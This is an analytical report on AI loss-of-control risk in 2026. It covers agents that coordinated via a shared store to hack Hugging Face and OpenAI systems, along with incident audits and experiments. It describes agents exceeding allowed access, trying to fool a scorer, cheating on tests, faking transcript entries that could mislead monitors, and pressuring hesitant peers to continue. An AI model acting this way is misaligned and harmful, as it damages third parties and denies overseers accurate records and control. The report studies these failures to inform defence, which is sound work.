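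Agents were already exchanging messages in the rebuilt store by the afternoon of 8 July. That night another agent, unaware of those messages, found its own way to leave notes and asked for help with an impossible task. This became the main board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Agents had therefore created a board at least three times in two months. The three occasions weren't fully independent, because OpenAI had trained the main model while the earlier board existed. That is also a reason wiping the store was a weak remedy. It erased the messages but didn't change the model, which may have learned to look for them.

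### What the agents wanted

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an early account, described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Later evidence showed that within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so their main project became finding a way to fool that scorer.

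OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they attacked another company to satisfy a rule that nobody was applying. This suggests they had no larger plan, but it is not very reassuring, because a narrow and mistaken goal was enough to motivate a large attack.

The board changed what the agents could do. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the rest. In one project, agents set up scripts that ran after they submitted their work and sent back information about the scorer that no agent could have collected for itself. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's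 milestones. This is good evidence for Anderson's point that safety in single agents may not carry over to groups.

### From the board to Hugging Face

The agents regained internet access on 8 July through the rebuilt package store, which still had flaws unknown to its maker. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and used it as an outside base. On 10 July an agent found working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users (14, by OpenAI's count) in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

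Fortune (2026), reporting on a conference talk by OpenAI executives, dates the hack of Hugging Face to 9 July, but both August reports place the first intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems early on 11 July. An agent used the borrowed accounts and a flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing to obtain internal credentials, which also went onto the board. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

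The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the tests.

At least five parties contributed a weakness: OpenAI, the maker of the package store, the Modal customer, the users whose credentials were public, and Hugging Face. Most of these weaknesses were mistakes that companies make all the time. The agent that found the credentials did not have to know how to use them, because it could post them for hundreds of others to try.

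### Restraint and monitoring

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during the main attack joined it. Agents that had doubts often continued under pressure from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because the action would harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

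Some agents refused to take part. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The veto worked because the first agent chose to comply. An agent that left the board did not stop the others, so a safe stop, which is a barrier when one agent works alone, gave almost no protection here. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

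OpenAI had left its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, switched off for these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved them after studying the incident, so the test favours them. Still, the agents often wrote openly about cheating, so an earlier version would have had plenty of evidence to detect.

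A monitor that relied on records of the agents' actions would have had a harder task, because the agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contain such false entries. All the known ones were small tests for a later attempt to deceive the scorer, but the same method could also deceive a security team reading the transcripts.

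### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Nobody has published an explanation. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the runs, because so many stopped together and none had written that its budget was about to run out.

The remaining agents kept going for another day and copied more data, including source code. On 13 July Hugging Face revoked their access and asked Modal to shut them out of the outside base. Some of these agents assumed the lockout was a service fault and waited. One told the board that a credential no longer worked.

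A safety filter meant to stop attackers delayed Hugging Face's responders. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that the commercial AI models they first tried refused to analyse the attack because the evidence contained so many malicious commands. The team switched to a model it could run on its own machines. A company with no alternative model ready would have lost more time.

OpenAI is not known to have deliberately helped end the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and the next day OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked.

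### The keys left in the store

On 13 July, while Hugging Face was shutting agents out, some of them stole a signing key from OpenAI's package store. Anyone with this key could create valid administrator credentials. The agents left a copy, along with the means to use it, in a part of the store that others could read.

Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found this material during a separate test. They used it to regain administrator rights over the store, then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI reports that agents read 956 stored secrets that day. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, although the company does not report that the agents interfered with monitoring.

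That tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. People were able to stop the agents, but the agents gained much of their access in the five and a half hours after the alert.

This is the clearest known case of one incident enabling another. It resembles the hypothetical hospital password case, except that both incidents happened inside one company. The agents that found the key did not need to communicate with the ones that had stolen it. Even if OpenAI had ended every run on 13 July, the key would still have been there. Responders therefore have to stop the agents and also find what they leave behind.

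The evidence for this step is thinner than for the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not examine it, because the period OpenAI chose ended on 13 July. OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security company working for OpenAI's lawyers, helped validate the key findings of its wider investigation. CrowdStrike has not published an account that would let outsiders check OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's repairs

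Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 parts of the store that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it found another version running and stopped it on 29 July. It also paused part of the training of its latest models, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

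OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also adding separate layers of network control, so that agents that defeat one shared service still face other controls.

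California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's summary, the complaint alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox in a later incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. No court has tested the claim, but if it is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting an escape than at stopping one.

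### Links that never formed

The agents did not establish themselves outside OpenAI. They could run commands on other companies' machines and held working cloud credentials, but neither August report describes an agent copying a model's weights. As long as the models ran only on OpenAI's computers, ending the runs stopped the agents.

They did not attack any system that lives directly depend on. Their goal led them to Hugging Face, which they thought held material about the test. A different task might have led elsewhere, as in the Medicare breach three weeks earlier.

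The attack could have spread further through software that other people or systems trust. The agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the proposal was closed without being merged. Inside OpenAI, they replaced a trusted file in the package store with one of their own. Other tests could then have loaded it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

No human attacker is known to have taken advantage of the events either, though the opportunity existed. The agents put stolen data and secrets, some of it encrypted, in public repositories, and on 19 July they may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. Criminals were already looking for such openings, including the group that stole keys from an AI vendor's test environment.

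The agents also did not adopt a lasting goal of their own. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), concluded that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". Neither August report describes an agent resisting a shutdown. However, nobody at OpenAI is known to have tried to shut these agents down between the restart on 7 July and the alert on 19 July, so they had little opportunity to resist.

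### How far one case supports the argument

The Hugging Face attack is direct, real-world evidence for the combination argument's premise that barriers can fail together. Flaws in the package store broke agents' isolation from the internet and from each other, and the stolen key connected two incidents six days apart.

The attack lends much less support to the premise that people couldn't stop the result. Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI could end the runs once it decided to. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the known harm looks closer to a deviation than to a bounded loss of control. For most of July, though, people did not know what was happening.

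A sceptic can also point out that any one of several changes might have prevented the attack. OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, removed the impossible tasks or switched on its monitors. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is a good reason to expect a lower rate of attacks from customers' agents. A lower rate is less reassuring when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents at once, because a single agent's request for help started the main board.

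OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These factors were causally linked, although "confluence" suggests that they happened to coincide. The impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to keep searching, and they found the package store while searching and each other through the store. An estimate of the risk made in June by multiplying three small probabilities, as if they were independent, would have been far too low.

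## Audits that compare many incidents

Comparing many incidents helps show whether the conditions behind a single case are common. Researchers who do this keep finding the conditions present in the Hugging Face attack: impossible tasks, persistent agents and a route to the internet. Their comparisons are less reliable for estimating how often barriers fail, because several of the incidents shared a cause and few reports mention attempts that a barrier blocked.

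### Bouke's 22 incidents

In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) examined 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 using one fixed list of questions. Each incident had to involve a language-model agent that took or attempted an out-of-scope action, and had to have a primary source, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a regulator. Bouke stopped searching when two consecutive rounds of queries found nothing new. For each incident, he recorded whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits, what allowed the action, whether the agent stopped, how many agents took part, and when the incident happened and became public.

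| Finding | Incidents, of 22 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope action took effect | 20 |
| Open internet access helped to let it through | 19 |
| The agent continued instead of stopping | 13 |
| The report does not mention stopping | 5 |
| Several agents took part | 7 |
| The agent could not complete the task within its limits | 6 |
| The report leaves unclear whether it could | 9 |

Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations and only one in ordinary use, so the list mostly describes agents under test. In the one from ordinary use, a coding agent deleted a company's production database. Among the incidents with a real out-of-scope effect, it is the only one where open internet access was not a factor, because the agent already had the permissions it needed.

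Bouke's internet access category is too broad to point to a single repair. It covers the connection that Anthropic and its evaluator left open by mistake, the access that AISI granted on purpose, and the sandbox that OpenAI's long-horizon model got past after an hour of searching. Checking the network settings would have caught the mistake but would not have helped in the other two cases.

In all seven incidents with several agents, the agents wrote to a shared place that nobody had intended them to use that way. These places included an internal package store, a code-hosting site, a disused wiki and public file-hosting services. The combination argument depends on one agent's discovery being able to reach another, and these incidents show that this can happen in quite different settings. The seven overlap somewhat, though. Bouke counts the messages that OpenAI's agents left in the package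 store in May separately from the Hugging Face attack, but the same store was central to both.

Some of the 13 agents that continued may have had no way to stop. Only one of the 22 reports makes clear whether the agent had a stopping mechanism, and in that case the mechanism was broken. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort, found that the command did not work, and tried to give up seven more times. A reader who saw only the outcome would have classed it as refusing to stop. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its break-ins once it recognised that the target was real.

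### Impossible tasks and the ratio of 47

For the Hugging Face attack, Bouke could quantify the link between unsolved tasks and the agents' message board by combining two figures from OpenAI's technical report. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were never solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Suppose the agents discussed 100 different tasks. Then 93 of them were never-solved tasks, or 47% of the 198. The remaining seven were 1% of the 700 tasks that some model had solved. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board. The actual number of discussed tasks does not matter, because it cancels out:

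$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. It also treats 93% as exact, although rounding alone would allow a result anywhere from about 44 to 51.

The ratio compares tasks and doesn't measure the effect of an impossible task on each attempt. An agent with a solvable task may finish early, while an agent with an impossible one keeps working until its budget runs out and so has longer to find the board. That extra time may explain part of the 47. OpenAI published no count of attempts that would separate the two explanations. A chart in its report does suggest that effort mattered. By Bouke's reading, almost no agents joined the board at the three lowest settings of reasoning effort, and about 7% did at the highest.

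Bouke also treats tasks that were never solved as impossible, although some of the 198 tasks may only be very hard. Even so, a ratio this large is hard to explain if impossible tasks and messages between agents merely coincided. The ratio comes from a single event, so it can't be used to predict the ratio in another test.

### One evaluator behind four companies' incidents

By 19 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. All four had used the same outside evaluator, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that the breaches were part of one issue and that it had told the developers in late July. The four disclosures are therefore weaker evidence that containment is failing independently in many places than four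 unrelated breaches would be.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a test in which a model helps a malicious employee access a fictional company's data. Staff had not noticed that the fictional name matched a real, little-known domain. The models had internet access, and in a handful of runs they attacked the real domain. It was so poorly protected that Irregular thinks most leading models could have broken in.

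Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one of them depended on a company's name, so an unlucky name cannot be the whole explanation. All three involved an open internet connection, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Unlike a bad name, which affects one test, a misunderstanding about internet access can affect any test the firm runs.

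The four companies' disclosures count as roughly one piece of evidence about barriers. They are stronger evidence about models, because each developer had trained its own and the models responded differently. Gemini stopped when it recognised a real target, and Opus 4.7 did not.

At least five of Bouke's 22 incidents took place in Irregular's tests. If those five are counted as one, 15 of 18 incidents involved open internet access, which is nearly the same share as before but reflects fewer separate mistakes.

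One supplier's error reached four competing companies, each with its own security staff, which is useful evidence for the argument that separate incidents could combine. Anthropic found the error by searching its own transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and told Irregular on 27 July.

However, it is a mild example of a common cause. The same barrier failed at several companies, but no company's breach made another's worse, and Irregular could disable the faulty test for everyone at once. The failure in the earlier example of the power companies would be much harder to contain, because one update disabled both the agents' judgement and the monitors meant to catch their errors.

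Nobody outside Irregular knows how widespread the fault was. The firm says the incidents made up fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it gave neither the number of simulations nor, as The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out, the total number of incidents. Irregular had earlier declined to tell The Record whether the fault had affected other clients.

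### Months between event and disclosure

Bouke's table gives the month of the event and the month of disclosure for 19 incidents. The median gap is three months and the longest is eleven. Most reports on evaluations omit the date of detection, but it can be pieced together in a few cases.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's test | January 2026 | August | September |
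| Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's test | April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Gemini in Irregular's test | May | Irregular told developers in late July | September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September |
| AISI's test | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

At the end of June 2026, at least ten of the incidents on Bouke's list had happened but were not yet public, so anyone looking for links between incidents would have had almost no evidence to examine. The incidents may also have begun earlier than the first disclosures suggested. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, cite an independent laboratory's finding that agents were probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March. Those agents had been doing ordinary data retrieval, which is evidence that the problem is not only a side effect of hacking tests.

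The delays mattered because one company's disclosure can prompt others to look for incidents of their own, as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to do. If OpenAI's agents had been caught and reported in May, Anthropic might have looked before some of its own incidents happened.

California's lawsuit cites the OpenAI run of 20 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, a person acknowledged the monitor's alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, so the run continued until engineers stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

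### Forty-four incidents, or tens of thousands

Published totals range from a few dozen to tens of thousands, mostly because they count different things. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's, and two companies each supplied one anonymously. METR selected the 18 as the most interesting cases from a much larger pool, having found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Bouke's list combines the cases in METR's risk report into a single row.

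METR scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent's deception could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. METR first compiled the list for a report covering February and March 2026. By July its conclusion was outdated, because the agents attacking Hugging Face had learned to put false entries in their transcripts.

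The much larger figure comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that relies on unnamed sources. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These include both failed and successful attempts, and some come from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most had caused no known harm.

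A large total is unsurprising at that scale. In tests that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could not solve without leaving its sandbox, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The total is therefore poor evidence that tens of thousands of barriers have failed, but it does suggest that agents test barriers far more often than one would infer from the published incidents.

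A rate is more informative than either total. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the coding sessions examined. Most of those sessions would never appear on a list of incidents.

### A scale of warning levels

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology tries to judge how serious the whole pattern is, using a method borrowed from intelligence agencies, which use it to warn of threats. It names seven indicators, behaviours that would be worrying if observed: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning level rises as these appear outside the laboratory, more often and in combination.

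| Level | Main conditions, abridged |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to one indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
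| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised and corrective measures ineffective, with harm at scale |

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology placed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's incidents and AISI's test at Level 2. It did so because the agents' actions had moved from test environments to real systems, and because all three cases showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. The same conditions also enabled all three: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet.

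The institute assigned Level 2, but its own criteria could support Level 3, for which two indicators in one system can be enough. It found three indicators in AISI's case and two in the Hugging Face attack. The institute does not explain why it chose the lower level. It may have judged the incidents too sporadic, but then the level reflects the analysts' overall impression more than the written conditions.

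The scale is also vulnerable to double counting. Similar incidents at several companies are grounds for Level 3, but Irregular's fault produced that pattern from one misunderstanding. An analyst would have to trace the causes before deciding whether four companies' breaches should raise the level.

### What incident counts leave out

Developers usually write incident reports because an action got past the barriers. The reports seldom mention blocked attempts, so Bouke could not calculate how often barriers held. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection, has the same gap. It contains 487 records of agent failures and vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2026, but its statistics leave out how well safety controls performed because the sources covered this too poorly.

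This omission makes barriers look weaker than they are. Undetected incidents have the opposite effect because nobody counts those failures. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

How a case becomes public can also create a misleading pattern. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 54% of the records involving fully autonomous systems and in 8% of those involving assistants. This gap may overstate the effect of autonomy, because the autonomous group contains more incidents from actual use, while researchers' demonstrations and reported vulnerabilities rarely involve a victim. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies when they depend on the press.

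Bouke coded the incidents himself, and a second coder answered three of the questions without seeing his answers. They agreed in 86% of incidents on whether several agents took part, in 77% on the question about stopping, and in only 55% on whether the task was possible. In most disagreements on that last question, one coder inferred an answer and the other wrote "unknown". The count of six impossible tasks is therefore much less reliable than the count of seven incidents with several agents. The second coder did not check the question behind the most striking figure, the 19 cases of open internet access.

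No one knows the total number of runs from which the 22 incidents came, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Where investigators have published the number of runs, the rates vary widely. The share of runs with unsanctioned actions in AISI's test was nearly 2,000 times the share with attacks in Anthropic's first review. Models faced such different situations in these two sets of runs that an average of the two rates would not describe either set.

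Bouke proposes that every incident report state whether the task was possible, whether the agent had a way to stop and used it, what let the action through, how many agents took part, and when the event happened, was detected and was disclosed. Such reports would make a shared cause much easier to spot. They would still cover only actions that got through, so measuring how often barriers hold requires an experiment that logs every attempt.

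## Controlled experiments on when agents overstep their limits

Unlike incident investigators, experimenters can put an agent in the same situation hundreds of times, change one condition, and count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations of agents alongside his incidents. In the one closest to the combination argument, *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked why an agent would overstep its limits when its task is legitimate, nobody is attacking it, and it could do the job properly.

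### A missing limit and an opportunity

In one of their simulated tasks, an agent must fix a faulty online service. It may prepare a return to the previous version, but it needs the release owner's approval to carry it out. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long jobs the software around an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. In this experiment, the summary kept the goal but left out the need for approval. The agent then changed the live service without approval.

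Ying and colleagues switched three conditions on and off: missing limits, as in that summary; an opportunity, meaning a tool that would really carry out the forbidden action; and pressure, such as a release deadline. Five models each did six kinds of task five times under each of the eight combinations, for a total of 1,200 runs. A run counted as a failure only if an out-of-scope action took effect. Ying and colleagues call this a loss of control, but they use the phrase in a much weaker sense than the official definitions do, since it would include cancelling a meeting without permission.

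Pressure mattered least. Even with the limits missing and an opportunity present, it raised the failure rate only from 49.3% to 60.7%, and one of the five models did slightly better under pressure. Pooling the runs with and without pressure leaves four groups of 300:

| | No opportunity to overstep | Opportunity to overstep |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in view | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

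If the two conditions merely added up, missing limits would contribute nothing and the opportunity 9.33 points, so the rate with both would be 9.33%. The actual rate was far higher:

$$(55.00 - 9.33) - (0 - 0) = 45.67 \text{ percentage points}$$

Both zeros follow from the definitions, because an agent with no means of overstepping can't produce an out-of-scope effect. The informative result is in the right-hand column, where removing the limits made failures almost six times as common. Still, an auditor who tested an agent with a faulty summary and no dangerous tool would have recorded no harm, and the fault would have shown up only after someone added the tool.

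Ying and colleagues then set ten new tasks. Every run combined pressure, an opportunity to overstep and missing limits, and agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs. When the experimenters restored the limits and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 0% over another 250 runs. Agents also stayed within their limits in 100 further runs with a summary that kept those limits, so summarising alone did not cause the overstepping. This comparison used the four tasks with the highest overstepping rates. On those four, agents overstepped in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits, compared with 62% across all ten tasks.

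Despite the drop to zero, written limits did not always stop agents in the first experiment. In a task about recovering a missing file or similar item, agents overstepped in 78 of 200 runs. Only 50 of the 200 runs combined missing limits with an opportunity to overstep, so at least 28 of the failures happened with the limits in view. There were exactly 28 such failures across all six tasks, so all of them came from this one. Agents in this task broke a rule they could read in 28 of 50 runs, or 56%, and two of the five models did so every time.

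Ying and colleagues label the mechanism in that task "path exhaustion", which suggests that the agent runs out of permitted places to look, and they give none of the ten later tasks this label. The path-exhaustion task is the most like the real incidents, since OpenAI's agents first tried to get through the package store when they were missing a file. Restoring a limit seems to work very well on an agent that has lost sight of it and much less well on one that is stuck.

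Agents can also fail when their limits change partway through a job. *CoSec* (2026) classified 795 security failures by agents whose permissions had changed. In 29.9% of them the agent carried on with earlier work as if nothing had changed, and in 19.4% it kept using a permission it had lost. These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often agents fail, but they are a reason not to expect a 0% failure rate wherever the rules are available.

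*The Missing Boundary* also does not show how often summaries omit limits in practice, because the experimenters removed the limits deliberately. OpenAI evidently thought forgetting was a problem in its long-horizon model, because it retrained the model to remember instructions better.

### Giving an agent a way to stop

An agent that can't finish its task within the rules needs an acceptable way to stop. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test or writing code that recognised it.

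OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of realistic software tasks. Zhong and colleagues then let the models end a run by submitting a phrase that handed a faulty task to a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option only slightly reduced performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks, so this barrier has little downside, at least for models that use it.

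When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after failing, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. The rise is small, but these models had at most ten submissions, whereas some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had budgets for days of work.

Safe stops may not account for the whole fall from 54% to 9%. Bouke points out that the experiment did not record stopping as a separate outcome, and that adding an option can change the rest of a model's behaviour. He also cites tests in which models were poor at recognising when to stop. In FeasiGen, which removes a tool that the task requires, nine models carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. In HopRefusalBench, which tests search agents, further searching overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of initially correct refusals. An agent can therefore stop safely and then reverse its own decision, much as one of the Hugging Face agents resumed after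 another told it to.

### Why the rates differ so much

Other experiments have produced figures that seem to contradict each other. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older models in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. In one example, a model refused to send $2,000 when it had only a text chat, but sent the money as two transfers of $1,000 when it had a payment tool.

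When the task also required some arithmetic, one of the two models, Llama 3.1, tried to make a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs where the environment blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of runs where the environment allowed them. Yu and colleagues measured these rates in separate runs, but Bouke treats them as attempts and successes in the same runs. The figures therefore don't mean that a barrier stopped half of the attempts. An experiment by Ivanov, which Bouke also lists, measured both in the same runs. The agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%), so counting only successes would miss most of the runs in which it tried.

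At the other extreme, *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found no overstepping in 840 runs. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, had instructions to complete every item in short queues of invoices, refunds and similar items. The rules made one item in each queue impossible to complete and required the agent to set it aside, but the agent could have completed it with a forbidden tool. The agents always set the item aside, even though this left the queue unfinished.

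Zero violations in 840 runs is somewhat reassuring about this kind of work. Each combination of model, reasoning level and task version had only 56 or 84 runs, so the true rate for any one combination could be as high as 5.2% or 3.5%, respectively. Pooling all 840 runs lowers the upper limit to about 0.4%, which would allow some 36 violations in 10,000 runs. Only 30 runs included a message, sent while the item was still open, saying that the forbidden tool would count towards the agent's target. By the same method, zero violations in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

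Bouke offers a way to fit such results together. He writes the chance that an agent produces an out-of-scope effect at a given attempt as

$$e = a \times b$$

where *a* is the chance that it tries an out-of-scope action and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the action take effect. The same low *e* can come from a well-behaved agent or from a strong barrier around a badly behaved one. Ivanov's agent had an *a* of 0.92 over a whole run and a *b* of about 0.13. The two numbers aren't independent traits of agent and environment, since an agent may try more often when it sees that an action is possible.

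Xu and Wu describe a forbidden tool that would have worked in the office experiment, so the low number must be *a*. Bouke thinks the test blocked the tool, which would have made *b* zero and prevented anyone from observing a violation whatever the agents tried. The task design may explain why *a* was low, since the rules were in the prompt, the jobs were short, and the agent had clear instructions for the item it couldn't complete.

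| Experiment | Limits in view? | Acceptable alternative | Could the forbidden action work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, ten tasks | No | Finish the task properly | Yes | 62% overstepped |
| The same ten tasks | Yes | Finish the task properly | Yes | 0% overstepped |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 | Yes | Fail the test | Yes | 54% cheated |
| The same, with a way to ask for help | Yes | Hand the task to a person | Yes | 9% cheated |
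| Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | Yes | Refuse the transfer | No | 82% tried |
| The same, without blocking | Yes | Refuse the transfer | Yes | 41% succeeded |
| Xu and Wu, GPT-5.6 | Yes | Set the item aside | Yes | 0% overstepped |

Differences between models explain some of the spread, but not all of it. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved perfectly in its 336 office runs but also took part in the Hugging Face attack. A company that relied on the model's good behaviour in routine work to predict how it would act on an impossible hacking task would be badly wrong.

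Reasoning effort also seems to matter only in some settings. It made no difference to rule-following in the office tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the reference solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. Looking up a solution doesn't necessarily break a rule, but an agent that searches more widely has more chances to find a route its operator overlooked. An invoice queue contains few such routes, which may explain the result in the office tasks.

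Better reporting would make it clearer when agents overstep their limits. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke reviewed, only 20 recorded safe stops and violations as separate outcomes, and 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from other failures. None published everything needed to compare the chance of overstepping at each attempt.

### A simulated company network

Overstepping a limit is only one part of a larger failure, since an agent might also have to get through a defended network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an AISI simulation of an attack on a weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

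By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

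Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to respond. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login. The network was small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation.

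Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

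The lack of a security team is the most important condition here, because whether separate incidents could combine into a loss of control depends on whether people can stop them in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A team that noticed the intrusion in the first few hours would have had about half a day to respond. But AISI took up to three days to notice its own agents' misbehaviour in July, which is more than enough time for a run of that length to finish. So having defenders would not be enough unless they acted quickly.

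### Running outside the developer's systems

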